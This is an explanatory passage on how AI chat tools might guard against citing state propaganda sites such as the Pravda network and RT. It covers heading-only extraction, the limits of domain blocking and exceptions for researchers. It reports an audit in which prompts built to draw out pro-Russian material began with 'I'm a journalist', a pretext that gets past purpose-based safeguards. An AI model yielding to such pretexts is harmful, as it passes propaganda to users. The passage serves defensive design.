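A tool can avoid disputes over whether a template's source is trustworthy by extracting only the headings from every page it uses as a template, even a respected newspaper's, and withholding the rest from the model that writes. Labels that state each source's role don't require a trustworthiness rating either.

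Blocking requires a list of untrusted sites, and it is hard to do thoroughly. OpenAI lets developers block up to 100 domains, while the Pravda network has about 150 websites, although blocking a domain also blocks its subdomains, such as NATO.news-pravda.com. Blocking RT's website would not have stopped ChatGPT from citing the RT article that an Azerbaijani site had reposted.

A block that worked would prevent legitimate research on propaganda. A historian who asked how the state outlet covered the February raid would get other people's descriptions of its coverage, or nothing. The tool could lift the block for questions like this and label the outlet as an object of study.

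People who simply want propaganda could use the same exception. In the audit by Maristany de las Casas, the questions designed to draw out pro-Russian material began with "I'm a journalist". Asking users to explain their purpose would therefore be a weak safeguard. Attaching the outlet's name to every quotation would be safer, because someone who later receives the historian's notes could still see where each quotation came from.
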